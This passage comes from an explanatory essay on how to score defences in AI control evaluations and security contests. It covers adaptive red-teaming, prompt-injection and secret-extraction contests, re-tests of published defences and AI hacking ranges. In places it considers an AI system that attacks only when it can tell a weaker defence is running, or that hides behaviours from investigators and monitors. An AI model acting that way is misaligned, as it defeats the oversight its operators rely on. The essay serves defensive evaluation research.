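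A company can fill in part of the curve by mixing defences. If it uses A on a random two-thirds of tasks and B on the rest, it keeps 90% of usefulness, and the rate for the attacks in this example would be at most about 6.7%, compared with 8% for A alone. This works only if the AI system can't tell which defence is running, because otherwise it will attack only when A is running.

### When the red team adapts

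So far the red team has used strategies written without knowledge of A or B. Now the evaluators tell it how each defence works and give it time to design adaptive attacks. It then makes another 500 attempts against each defence, using the best strategy it has found for that defence.

This time 100 attempts succeed against A and 30 against B. The attack success rate has risen from 8% to 20% against A (interval about 16.7% to 23.7%) and from 4% to 6% against B (interval about 4.2% to 8.4%). Neither defence has changed, so usefulness without attacks is still 95% for A and 80% for B.

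A still wins at a floor of 90%, and B still wins at a floor of 75%. But the case for a 90% floor is now weaker, because keeping the extra 15 points of usefulness means accepting 14 more successful attacks in every 100 attempts, instead of 4 more.

The new result for A is 20%, although the original interval was calculated correctly and went up to only 10.7%. A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in sampling one attack. Making 50,000 attempts with the old strategy would have narrowed the interval around 8% without revealing that a better strategy existed.

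A rise of this size is realistic. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested a group of defences against fixed and adaptive attacks. On one small model, the highest attack success rate, averaged over the defences, was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. The gap was smaller on another model, at 11.5 percentage points. Some defences that did best against the fixed attacks had attack success rates of up to 50% against the adaptive ones.

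### What the builder added

A defence can win without improving on what the company already uses. Defence A, for example, might win at a floor of 90% because no other entry met that floor.

A fairer measure of a builder's contribution is the improvement over a stated baseline after the red team has adapted to both:

*contribution of d* = *M(baseline)* − *M(d)*, with both measured against adaptive attacks and *u(d)* at or above the floor

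Suppose the company in the example already has a standard safeguard, which keeps 95% of usefulness. The red team succeeds against it in 12% of attempts when it uses the fixed strategies and in 22% once it has adapted.

| Defence | Usefulness | Attack success, fixed attacks | Attack success, adaptive attacks | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95% | 12% | 22% | – |
| A | 95% | 8% | 20% | 2 points |
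| B | 80% | 4% | 6% | 16 points, if the floor is 80% or lower |

Against fixed attacks, A seemed to improve on the baseline by 4 points. Against adaptive attacks the improvement is 2 points, and with 500 attempts against each, its interval runs from about −3 to 7, so A may add nothing. B adds a great deal, but only for people who can accept 80% usefulness.

The red team must adapt its attacks to both defences, because otherwise the comparison can easily exaggerate the new defence's improvement. If A's builder compared the baseline's 22% under adaptive attacks with A's 8% under fixed attacks, the improvement would appear to be 14 points. The same error is harder to spot when the red team has studied the baseline for a year and the new defence for an afternoon. The evaluators should therefore give the red team the same time, information and computing power for each defence, and report what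 they provided.

A defence's score also depends on the baseline. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of attacks and defences for language models, measures each defence's gain in percentage points and its loss of usefulness against the same undefended system. One defence gained 3.8 points but lowered three measures of usefulness by between 2.8 and 9.7 points, and it was also the slowest. An undefended system is an easy baseline to reproduce, but it can overstate what a new defence adds for a company that already has safeguards. A new defence that catches only the attacks those safeguards already catch would score well against this baseline but add no protection.

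Sheshadri and colleagues show why a baseline should be a complete working system. Their investigator identified the hidden behaviour about 37% of the time using ordinary conversation alone, and over 50% of the time with the best extra tools. A toolmaker's contribution is therefore only the improvement over 37%. Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them alone, but didn't help the investigator because it used them too little or couldn't pick out the useful results. A safeguard that does well in isolation could help less than expected in a larger defence for similar reasons.

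Cutting the attack success rate from 22% to 20% and cutting it from 3% to 1% are both improvements of 2 percentage points, but the second prevents two-thirds of the successful attacks. Evaluators should therefore publish the rates before and after, not only the difference.

### What an outsider can check

If the evaluators release the defence, the tasks, the recorded attacks and the rules for judging harm, an outsider can rerun the 500 attempts, remeasure usefulness and check the arithmetic. They can also dispute the definition of harm. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, investigator and evaluation code, so anyone with enough computing power can rerun their comparison.

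But reruns confirm only that A's true worst case is at least roughly 20% and B's at least roughly 6%. Both would still be true if an untried attack could beat B half the time. B's lead is good evidence only if the red team attacked B as skilfully and as hard as it attacked A.

So the builder's credit depends on the red team's ability, and *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* identifies no reliable way to demonstrate that a red team is better at defeating safeguards than the AI system it stands in for. The paper gives some reasons to think it may be, at least for now. A red team can try again after a failure, while a deployed AI system would probably be caught. The red team can also have inside knowledge of the company's security, tools the AI system lacks, and help from weaker, trusted AI systems. These arguments are reasonable but become less convincing as AI systems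 become more capable. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, accept that a red team probably won't think of every strategy, and say developers must instead argue that it is good enough at finding strategies compared with the attackers it represents.

Outsiders also have to trust that the red team wanted to succeed. A company's own red team may know that finding a serious flaw will delay a product. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* suggests paying red teams more for bigger flaws, making sure their pay doesn't depend on the company's success, and bringing in outside experts, but it regards the right incentives as an open problem. If the red team publishes its failed strategies and the hours it spent on each defence, readers can at least see whether it tried the obvious strategies, though they must still trust that the log is complete.

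Such records are uncommon in alignment research. Only one of the ten papers in Navaie's pilot met the study's standard for transparency, and only one met its standard for complete reporting. Nine of the ten did discuss their limitations, so the main problem seems to be that researchers don't give readers the means to investigate the doubts they disclose.

Builders sometimes have a good reason to keep parts of a defence secret, because an AI system that has read a full description may find the defence easier to defeat. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* recommends withholding some details for this reason. A compromise is to let independent testers examine the defence under secure conditions. Bengio and colleagues report in the Singapore document that researchers now agree that deeper access allows better outside scrutiny and that secure facilities can provide it with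 limited risk. They add that companies and auditors have put less of this into practice than is technically possible. With independent testing, the public has to trust the testers for the score instead of the builder.

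## What happens when a contest rewards both builders and breakers?

A good score for a defence means little if the red team was weak or had reasons to hold back. A contest can reduce both risks by opening the defences to many outside breakers and paying them for what they find. Computer security researchers have run contests of this kind since the mid-2010s, and a few also have prizes for builders.

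### The three phases of Build It, Break It, Fix It

In security contests, people usually attack a system or protect one that the organisers supply. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes a contest in which teams also write the system themselves. It has three phases of about two weeks each.

In the build-it phase, teams write a program to a published specification, which covers what the program must do and what an attacker must be unable to do. One task was a log of people entering and leaving the rooms of an art gallery. Someone who has the log file but not the secret token that unlocks it should not be able to read or alter the entries. The other task was a cash machine and a bank that communicate over a network the attacker controls. A program must pass the organisers' mandatory tests to reach the next phase.

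In the break-it phase, teams download the qualifying programs, including the source code, and look for defects. A breaker must prove each defect with a test case, which is a list of commands and the output a correct program would give. The contest's computers run the test on the target program and on a reference program, called the oracle, and accept the report only if the oracle passes and the target program fails.

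This check can't detect the theft of a secret, because a program can leak the secret and still give all the right outputs. For the log task, the organisers therefore gave breakers some log files without the token or the commands that produced them. A breaker who could correctly state what such a file contained demonstrated a privacy failure. For the cash machine, the contest's computers picked a random sum and account name, and the breaker had to discover one of them. A breaker is very unlikely to guess a random value, so nobody had to judge how convincing the attack was.

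In the fix-it phase, builders see the accepted reports and repair their programs, mainly so that the organisers can count the defects. Ten reports might describe ten defects or the same defect ten times, and the organisers have no automatic way to tell. If one repair makes the tests from all ten reports pass, the reports count as one defect. The organisers check that each repair corrects only one conceptual mistake, because otherwise a builder could combine every correction into a single repair and be penalised for only one defect.

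### Scoring an invented team

The scoring uses a constant, *M*, which the organisers set to 50 in 2015.

| Result | Effect on the builder's score |
|---|---|
| Passing a mandatory correctness test | + *M* |
| Passing an optional correctness test | + *M*/2 |
| Performance test | + *M* × (worst − own result) / (worst − best) |
| Each unique correctness defect | − *M*/2 |
| Each unique crash that violates memory safety | − *M* |
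| Each unique security failure | − 2*M* |

The positive items make up the "ship score", which measures the program before anyone attacks it. The negative items make up the "resilience score", which is zero at best. Breakers earn the points the builder loses, but if *N* breakers find the same defect, each gets 1/*N* of the points. Builders and breakers have separate rankings and prizes, and a team can enter both.

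Suppose a team passes ten mandatory tests (500 points) and three optional ones (75 points). Its program takes 4 seconds in the only performance test, where the fastest entry takes 2 and the slowest takes 12, so the team earns 50 × (12 − 4) / (12 − 2) = 40 points. Its ship score is 615.

Breakers then file six valid correctness reports against the program. One breaker also finds a memory-safety crash, and four breakers find the same security failure. The team discovers that two mistakes caused all six correctness reports, and repairs both. It loses 50 points for those two mistakes, 50 for the crash and 100 for the security failure, which leaves 415. Without the repairs, it would have lost 150 points for the correctness reports instead of 50, and finished with 315.

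The four breakers who found the security failure get 25 points each, while the only one who found the crash gets 50, even though the crash is less serious. This gives breakers a reason to look in difficult places for defects that others miss.

If nobody had found the security failure, the team would have finished with 515 points for exactly the same program.

### What happened in 2015

Ruef and colleagues ran three contests in 2015, with 116 teams in all. In the spring contest, 68 teams filed 24,796 test cases. The oracle automatically rejected 15,314, and 375 repairs resolved 2,252 of the remaining 9,482. The organisers needed one full-time person and two part-time judges. They could not have run a contest this large if people had had to read every report.

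Teams' repairs resolved only about 24% of the accepted reports in spring and about 39% in the autumn contests (966 of 2,482). Many teams repaired nothing, although repairs could only have helped their scores. Ruef and colleagues suspect that teams with no chance of winning had little reason to continue. Most entrants were taking the contest as the final part of an online course, and some may already have had enough points to pass.

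As a result, the teams with the lowest resilience scores were overwhelmingly those that hadn't made any repairs. Ruef and colleagues conclude that they can't treat the resilience score as a good measure of quality, so they use a cruder one based on whether anyone demonstrated at least one security-relevant bug in the program. This is a considerable setback for a contest meant to measure builders. The scoring rules were sensible, but they relied on builders doing tedious work at the end, and most builders had no reward for doing it. Ruef and colleagues suggest giving every participant a prize in proportion to their final score.

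Teams that had qualified as builders found about five more security bugs on average than teams that hadn't, after allowing for team size and which contest they entered. Building a program, such as one for a cash machine, probably teaches a team where other teams' versions go wrong. The comparison is rather weak, though, because only 15 of the 108 breaking teams had not qualified as builders. Better programmers may also be better at both jobs. Automated bug-finding tools gave no significant advantage, perhaps because the security failures in these tasks mostly came from faulty designs, which such tools are bad at recognising.

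The weights in the scoring table matter too. Programs in C or C++ earned on average 92 more ship points than programs in other statically typed languages, such as Java, and 121 more than programs in dynamically typed ones, such as Python, mainly because they did better on the performance tests. But breakers found security bugs in 12 of the 16 C and C++ programs, and memory errors accounted for much of the difference in security bugs from other languages. A builder loses 50 points for a memory-safety crash. Going by these averages, a team could choose C, lose points for one such crash and still finish ahead of a team with a slower and safer program.

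Ruef and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how heavily to penalise security failures relative to correctness defects. The 2015 contest used a ratio of four to one, which the organisers thought worked better than the two-to-one ratio in an earlier contest. Any ratio sets how much ordinary performance security is worth, much as a usefulness floor does in a control evaluation.

### Duplicates, collusion and defects that nobody finds

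Breakers could flood a contest like this with trivial or repeated reports, so the organisers limited each team to ten correctness reports per program in spring and five in autumn. A team that wanted more points had to examine more programs.

The scoring also discourages some kinds of cheating. A builder and a breaker have little to gain from helping each other, because the builder loses points when the breaker reports a defect, and the breaker loses points by concealing one. Two builders could gain from sharing code if the contest has several prizes, so the organisers look for copied code. They can't detect private advice, but they regard it as a minor threat because it would tend to produce more secure programs.

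Two breakers might also swap discoveries. Ruef and colleagues argue that splitting the points removes the reason to do so, and in the simplest case they are right. Suppose Ann's team has found one security failure and Bob's team another, each worth 100 points. If they swap, each team gets half the points for both failures, which is still 100.

The argument fails if a third team has found both defects. Ann and Bob then start with 50 points each and the third team has 100. If Ann and Bob swap defects, all three teams have about 67 points, so Ann and Bob each gain about 17 and the third team loses about 33. Splitting the points therefore weakens the incentive to collude but doesn't remove it. Splitting also depends on builders fixing the defects, because the organisers generally can't tell that two correctness reports describe the same defect until the builder fixes it.

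Defects that nobody finds are a more basic limitation. Ruef and colleagues say they can't guarantee that breakers will find every defect. Breakers may lack the time or skill, and some programs may get less scrutiny than others. Breakers also can't report some real defects. In the cash machine task, for example, the organisers had to disallow reports that a program hangs or loses messages, because an attacker who controls the network can cause both. The judge also couldn't determine whether two privacy failures had the same cause, so it counted at most one per program. A program with five privacy holes therefore lost no more points than a program with one.

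None of these defects lowers a builder's score. The public scoreboard helps a little, because breakers can see which programs have no reports against them and target those. Ruef and colleagues also propose having professional testers or automated tools attack the same programs, to show how much the ordinary breakers miss.

### Paying three times as much for a patch

The AI Cyber Challenge more directly prioritises the builder's work. DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran it from 2023 to 2025. Teams built AI systems that find and repair security flaws in real open-source software without human help. In the 2025 final, seven systems ran for about 143 hours on software in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws.

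A team could earn up to 2 points for an input that proves a flaw exists, and up to 6 for a patch that removes the flaw and keeps the software working. Both lost value over time, down to half at the deadline. DARPA (2025) announced the three-to-one weighting five months before the results. *SoK* (2026), which shares its short title with the comparison of language-model defences discussed earlier, is the fullest analysis of the contest. It explains that the weights reflect the benefit to software developers, since a patch fixes the flaw and a proof only shows that it exists.

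According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, which is 68% of the planted flaws and 80% of those found. According to the later analysis, they also found 25 flaws that nobody had planted and patched 12 of them. The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

The weighting visibly affected the ranking. The winner, Team Atlanta, earned 171.0 points for patches and 79.6 for proofs. Another team had the second-highest proof score, 70.1, but a bug in its submission system held its patch score to 14.2, and it finished sixth.

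The organisers also changed how they checked patches. In the 2024 semi-final, a team could submit patches only for flaws it had found itself, which penalised systems that were good at repairing flaws but bad at finding them. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against the inputs all the teams had submitted for that flaw, plus some of their own. Each team's inputs therefore made the tests of its rivals' patches more demanding, whether or not the team cared about those patches.

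Automatic checks can overrate a builder's work. The analysts gave two simpler AI agents the planted flaws and inputs that triggered those flaws, then ran automatic checks on the resulting patches. One agent's patches passed for 53 flaws and the other's for 57. Human reviewers then rejected the patches for 20 of the 53 and 26 of the 57. Some patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed features that the tests didn't cover. The human review took two person-weeks.

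Patches are as hard to verify as other defences because a fixed set of tests can't cover every input that reaches the flaw or every feature the repair might have damaged.

The teams also did not try to break each other's patches. The test inputs exploited the original flaws, so none of them was an adaptive attack on a patch. The *SoK* analysis lists having systems attack their competitors' patches as an idea for future contests. The contest's predecessor, DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, did have teams defend against their opponents' exploits, but on software made for that event.

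### Credit for a defence that somebody broke

A 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, shows that a builder can earn credit even if the defence eventually fails. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues report in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) that 39 teams submitted 72 defences, each meant to stop a language model from revealing a secret string. The organisers accepted 44 after testing whether the model could still answer ordinary questions.

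Sixty-five teams then attacked the defences. They could practise on each one as much as they liked before making attempts that counted, which let them adapt their attacks. For every defence, at least one team extracted the secret.

Each defence began with a value of 1, which fell by 15% whenever another team extracted its secret. After *n* teams the value is 0.85 to the power *n*, or about 0.44 after five teams and 0.20 after ten. The defence with the highest value won. If the organisers had scored defences as pass or fail, every builder would have failed. The best three defences and the best three attacks received cash prizes.

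A defence's value also gave attackers a reason to try hard targets. An attacker's points for extracting a secret depended partly on how few attempts it took, and the organisers multiplied them by the defence's current value. Breaking a defence that had defeated nearly every other team was therefore worth far more than breaking an easy one. The attacker's points fell if other teams broke the same defence later, so the score reflected how hard the defence turned out to be.

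Attackers extracted a secret in only 5,461 of the 137,063 recorded conversations, or 4%. Many of the rest were practice, so this isn't strictly an attack success rate, but it shows that an average can look reassuring even when every defence has failed. Two of the three winning defence teams also won prizes for attack, which fits the 2015 finding that builders make good breakers.

The models in this contest are long out of date, and the task was narrow, so the results are weak evidence of how well defences work today. The scoring rule is still useful because it counts how many independent teams beat a defence, so one lucky or unusually talented breaker can dominate it less easily than a worst-case score. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to what the best attacker would do. A defence that one team can beat every time would rank above one that five teams can each beat occasionally.

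### Who pays for defences now?

Several recent contests have paid builders, and the largest that deals with AI models themselves is Amazon's. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes the first edition, in which five university teams built AI coding assistants and five others built automated attackers that tried to obtain insecure code or help with a cyberattack. Amazon ranked builders and breakers separately, and the second-placed defending team won $100,000, according to Czech Technical University's *CTU's team AlquistCoder places second in Amazon Nova AI Challenge finals*.

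Amazon scored each defence by multiplying the share of attacks it stopped by the fourth power of its usefulness, measured as a fraction of the original model's, so even a modest loss of usefulness lowered the score sharply. In the first tournament, one assistant stopped 87.1% of attacks but kept only about 75% of its usefulness and scored 27.1, while another stopped just 50.3% of attacks, kept all its usefulness and scored 50.3. The formula deters builders from trying to win by refusing requests, as the organisers intended, but a company worried about rare and very damaging attacks might well prefer the first assistant.

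Amazon similarly reduced an attacker's score if their successful attacks resembled one another, so finding several tricks earned more points than repeating one.

The judging was harder to automate than in 2015. A program could check code for known kinds of vulnerability, but three security experts had to vote on whether an assistant had helped with something malicious. To make this manageable, Sahai and colleagues had the experts focus on the attacker's request. If the request was malicious and the assistant replied with any code, even harmless code, the attacker won. For malicious requests, the score therefore measured whether the assistant provided code rather than whether that code could do harm.

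Amazon ran a second contest in 2026. Its *Call for Proposals* offered $250,000 in sponsorship to each selected team and another $700,000 in cash prizes to the winners. Amazon scheduled the announcement of winners for October 2026. The official rules again rank builders and breakers separately, but every builder must now also do some breaking by creating simulated malicious users that test rival builders' assistants.

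Prizes specifically for control are much smaller. Horizon Omega's *AI Control Hackathon 2026 retrospective* describes a week-long event in June 2026 with separate tracks for building defences, attacking them and extending the testbed. About 50 people took part and eight teams formed. Redwood Research supplied $1,100 in cash prizes and helped judge. All three top places went to defence work. First prize went to a team that examined when a measured false-alarm rate below 1% is good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. This is encouraging for anyone who wants builders to get credit for careful measurement, but one event with eight teams is too small to generalize from.

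Other contests pay breakers in ways that could help builders. Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming*, a contest in attacking AI agents, set aside $10,000 for participants who found models refusing harmless requests, with $500 for each of the top 20. Most red-teaming prizes reward only finding harm, so the organisers have to measure lost usefulness with a fixed set of tests. Paying people to look for lost usefulness gives that half of a builder's score the same kind of scrutiny as the security half.

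### What a control evaluation has, and what it lacks

The builders' scores in these contests were credible because the organisers had published the criteria for success, a judge with no stake in the result applied them, and many outsiders could win something by proving a builder wrong.

| Contest | Who tests the defence | Who judges | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build It, Break It, Fix It, 2015 | Other entrants, with the source code | A reference program; people check the repairs | Separate for builders and breakers |
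| AI Cyber Challenge final, 2025 | Inputs from all seven teams and the organisers | A program | One ranking, with patches worth three times as much as proofs |
| SaTML, 2024 | Other entrants, after unlimited practice | A program that checks the secret | Separate for builders and breakers |
| Amazon, 2025 | Five attacking teams | A program and a panel of experts | Separate for builders and breakers |

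A control evaluation usually has a specification, because its testbed fixes the tasks, the tools and the definitions of harm, and anyone can read them before entering a defence. But this specification is less complete than the 2015 contest's. That contest's oracle was a reference program that gave the correct output for any list of commands, so a breaker could earn points for a mistake that nobody had anticipated. No reference program can supply the correct behaviour of an AI agent doing a week of open-ended software work, so the evaluators have to list the harms in advance. A breaker who causes an unlisted harm may earn no points for it.

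Control evaluations can often have an automatic judge too, provided that the harm leaves a trace a program can check, such as a deleted file or a password sent to the wrong address. But judging takes more work than it did in 2015. A test case for a gallery log generally passes or fails, so the oracle can decide quickly. An attack by an AI system might work 6% of the time, so the judge needs hundreds of runs to measure that rate. Harms that need a human opinion, like the malicious requests in Amazon's contest, take even more work to judge.

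Of the parts of such a contest, control evaluations are most likely to lack independent breakers. Evaluators need only one red team to produce a score, and that team may work for the same company as the builders. The 2015 contests had 108 breaking teams. Most were also builders, but they attacked other teams' programs and competed for separate breaking prizes. The June 2026 hackathon shows that outsiders will attack control defences for modest rewards, but it had only eight teams to cover three kinds of work.

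Organisers who supply the red team themselves can also spread its effort unevenly. They supply it in the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect networks from live attack. Anthropic entered its AI model Claude in a qualifying round in February 2025, and Claude came 10th of 28. The company notes that the attackers targeted Claude less aggressively than the human teams, so the ranking doesn't show where Claude would have placed under equal pressure. In a 2026 contest, an all-AI team from Anthropic came seventh of 11, according to The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). That time, two of the human attackers, working with AI agents, concentrated on the AI team while their colleagues attacked the students. This ensured that someone tested the AI team, but not that every team faced an equally good attacker.

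Prizes for successful attacks give breakers a reason to avoid the best defences, so those defences may get less scrutiny. SaTML's rule counteracts this by raising the reward for breaking harder targets, but it still doesn't reward attempts that fail.

Amazon's 2026 arrangement offers a partial answer. A team's university gets the $250,000 whether or not the team wins, as long as the team keeps taking part and follows the rules, with any prizes on top. Outside breakers in a control evaluation could similarly receive a fixed fee for an agreed amount of work on each defence and a bonus for each new successful attack. The money should come from someone other than the builder, and the fee should not depend on what the breakers find. This would cost more than a prize alone, particularly if each defence needs several teams, and somebody would have to check that the breakers did the work they were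 paid for.

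## How long does a defence keep its good score?

Attackers keep learning after a contest ends, so a builder's score from 2018 lasts only until somebody finds a better attack. A breaker's demonstration from the same year still holds for the version tested. Researchers have re-tested enough published defences to give some idea of how long such scores last.

### Re-tests of published defences

The longest record is for image classifiers. A defence's score here is its robust accuracy, the share of test images the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

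In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested nine defences from papers accepted for the ICLR 2018 conference. These were all the accepted defences that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, apart from two that came with mathematical proofs. They defeated six completely and one partly. Their paper appeared in February and the conference began at the end of April, so most of these defences had lost their good scores before their builders presented them.

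The seven defences, including PixelDefend, made successful attacks hard to find but did not remove them. The builders had not adapted their tests to this, so when a search for attacks failed, they wrongly concluded that the classifier was robust. One team's strongest attack left its classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and the team dismissed a more thorough attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and his colleagues carried out a more thorough attack and reduced the accuracy to zero.

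*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences whose builders tested them with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by early 2020. But when Tramèr and colleagues re-tested 13 recent defences from three leading conferences, none kept the accuracy its builders had claimed, and most gave no protection. Many builders had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence and had not redesigned it for their own. The re-testers needed only well-known techniques, so the builders could have found the same weaknesses.

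*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) also cites an earlier study, from 2017, in which Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten methods they tested for detecting altered pictures. Across the three studies, 30 of 32 defences failed at least partly. Nicholas Carlini took part in all three, which suggests that a defence could keep a good score for years only because a few unusually skilled people hadn't yet tried to break it.

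These scores were too high on the day the builders published them, and the re-tests only brought the error to light.

Two of the nine defences from 2018 held up. One was adversarial training, in which builders train a classifier on pictures they have already attacked. Athalye and colleagues could not push its accuracy below 47%. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, the same defence stood at 44.04% in April 2026, so eight years of better attacks had lowered its accuracy by about three points. The other was a variant of adversarial training. Its builders, who had used a strong attack in their own tests, claimed only 16% accuracy, and this claim held up when claims of 80% for other defences failed.

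Defences for language models have a similar record. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 of them and achieved attack success rates above 90% against most, although the original papers for most of them had reported rates near zero.

Follow-up tests found some exceptions. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI attacker that learned from its failures and made more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups. All the defences that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one defence that held used ordinary software to check the model's replies before the user saw them, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

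*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a small, preliminary test of another safeguard that sits outside the model. Attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time before the attacker adapted and 2.6% afterwards. An attacker who has adapted can still use the old attacks, so the true worst-case success rate can't have fallen. The drop probably reflects chance or a weak adaptive attack. Both results are encouraging, but neither defence has yet faced years of attack by outsiders.

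### Leaderboards that let a score fall

The maintainers of a standing leaderboard keep correcting its scores as they go out of date. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains why earlier efforts had gone out of date. Two contests at the NeurIPS conference, in 2017 and 2018, had deadlines, so they recorded only the best defences at the time. The RobustML website listed builders' claims alongside re-tests by outsiders, but outsiders sent in too few re-tests.

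RobustBench's organisers run the same four attacks against each entry themselves, then invite anyone to submit attacks that lower the score further. The leaderboard shows both the score from the four standard attacks and the lowest score that any attack has produced. Software flags entries for which the standard attacks may be unreliable, and the organisers attack those again with methods designed for them.

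As of April 2026, the entry with the leaderboard's highest score against the standard attacks had fallen from 75.28% to 73.10% under an adapted attack, which put it second to a defence with 73.71%. Another entry had dropped from 71.28% to 64.20%. A builder on this leaderboard can lose a few points and keep the rest of the credit, which isn't possible for a paper that claims outright robustness.

To achieve this, the organisers exclude three kinds of defence that they have no reliable standard way to attack, including defences with random components. Croce and colleagues accept that this may bias the leaderboard, but think a reliable score matters more than openness to every idea. A control evaluation could do the same by admitting only defences that the usual red team knows how to attack. Scores would then last longer, but the evaluation might turn away a good defence because it is unusual.

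The leaderboard also covers only a narrow threat. In its main ranking, the attacker may change each pixel by up to 8 on a 255-point scale. Croce and colleagues consider resistance to such changes necessary but not sufficient for a robust classifier.

Ranking defences by robust accuracy can also draw attention away from their drawbacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares defended models with undefended ones of the same design on one of these image sets, and finds that the defended models' accuracy on ordinary pictures is 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points lower.

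### Guarantees against future attacks

Certified robustness goes further. For changes up to a set size, its proofs put a floor under the true score, while testing with attacks gives a ceiling:

*certified accuracy* ≤ *true robust accuracy* ≤ *accuracy under the attacks tried*

Better attacks can lower the ceiling but not the floor. One certified model on RobustBench has a floor of 32.24% and a ceiling of 32.64%, so future attacks that stay within the limit on how much they may change a picture can lower its score by at most 0.4 percentage points. A red team's results alone can't provide that guarantee.

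The same model labels 44.73% of ordinary pictures correctly, while the 2018 model with adversarial training labels 87.14% correctly. The 2018 model's robust accuracy, though unproven, is probably higher too, so few people would choose the certified model for real work.

The difficulty is partly mathematical. A survey of certified robustness by Li, Xie and Li, also titled *SoK*, explains that calculating the floor exactly takes too long for large networks. Faster methods can handle large networks by approximating, but the floor they guarantee is often well below the true score.

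Stronger guarantees can also reduce practical robustness. In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026), accuracy under tested attacks falls as the proof covers a wider range of changes. Progress is also slow. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.37 percentage points over the best earlier methods of its kind on two image datasets.

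Control evaluations have no obvious equivalent of a certificate. A mathematician can write a proof about a limit such as "no pixel changes by more than 8 steps", but an AI agent that writes software for a week can act in so many ways that nobody knows how to state a similar limit that still covers the harms that matter.

### What cryptographers do instead

Cryptographers have the most experience of crediting builders for defences that withstand attack. According to Nasr and colleagues, cryptographers call a defence robust only if the strongest human attackers, with large computing budgets, can't reliably get past it. They also assume that the attacker knows the design.

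In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited proposals for encryption and digital signatures that would resist quantum computers. It accepted 69 candidates for the first round in late 2017, published the designs and let anyone attack them. Outsiders broke several within weeks. By July 2020, NIST had reduced the field to seven finalists and eight alternates.

One of the finalists was Rainbow, a signature method from 2005. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM Research, showed that a laptop could recover a secret key for Rainbow's smallest proposed setting in about a weekend. SIKE, which was based on a 2011 idea for agreeing on secret keys, lasted a few months longer. NIST moved it into a fourth round of study on 5 July 2022. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that broke its smallest setting in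 about an hour on a single processor core.

NIST chose four other methods that July: Kyber for agreeing on keys, and Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+ for signatures. In August 2024 it published final standards based on three of them: ML-KEM (from Kyber), ML-DSA (from Dilithium) and SLH-DSA (from SPHINCS+). In March 2025 it selected another method, HQC, as a backup for ML-KEM.

Rainbow had been public for about 17 years when it was broken, and the idea behind SIKE for about 11, so a long record of surviving attacks is good evidence that a method is secure, but not proof. The competition still worked, because both failures came before either method became a standard. NIST also chose methods that rely on different mathematical problems, so that one later discovery is less likely to break them all.

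A control evaluation can copy cryptography's public rounds of attack and its use of a backup, but not its timescale. A cipher can stay the same for decades, while a company may replace its AI model several times a year, so a five-year trial of the model's safeguards would end long after the company had retired the model. Some control defences also need secrecy, which a cryptographer would treat as a design weakness.

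### When the attackers themselves improve

The image defences failed because people searched more carefully, mostly with existing techniques. A defence can also lose its good score because attackers gain new abilities. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave an example in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026).

Zero Energy is a simulated company network that AISI uses to test how well AI models can hack. The designers strengthened its security and, unlike in earlier tests, planted no route for the attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that they spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through.

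OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed. An unrelated fault cut its twelfth run short. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes several conditions that favoured the attackers. AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards. The network ran automatic protection software but had no active defenders, human or AI, to notice an intrusion and respond. Some Windows security features were off because they didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into, although they still had no login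 details. The network was small and had no real users, and the models had a single narrow goal.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. However, the models had no internet access or human help, and AISI thinks they can probably do more than the test showed.

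AISI designed the test to measure attackers, but the result can also serve as a score for the network. The attack success rate was 0% with one model and 100% with its successors. The 0% was accurate but useless as a forecast. The router mistake complicates this reading because the network was weaker than its designers believed. It probably doesn't explain the difference between the models, since Mathur says the older one failed under the test conditions.

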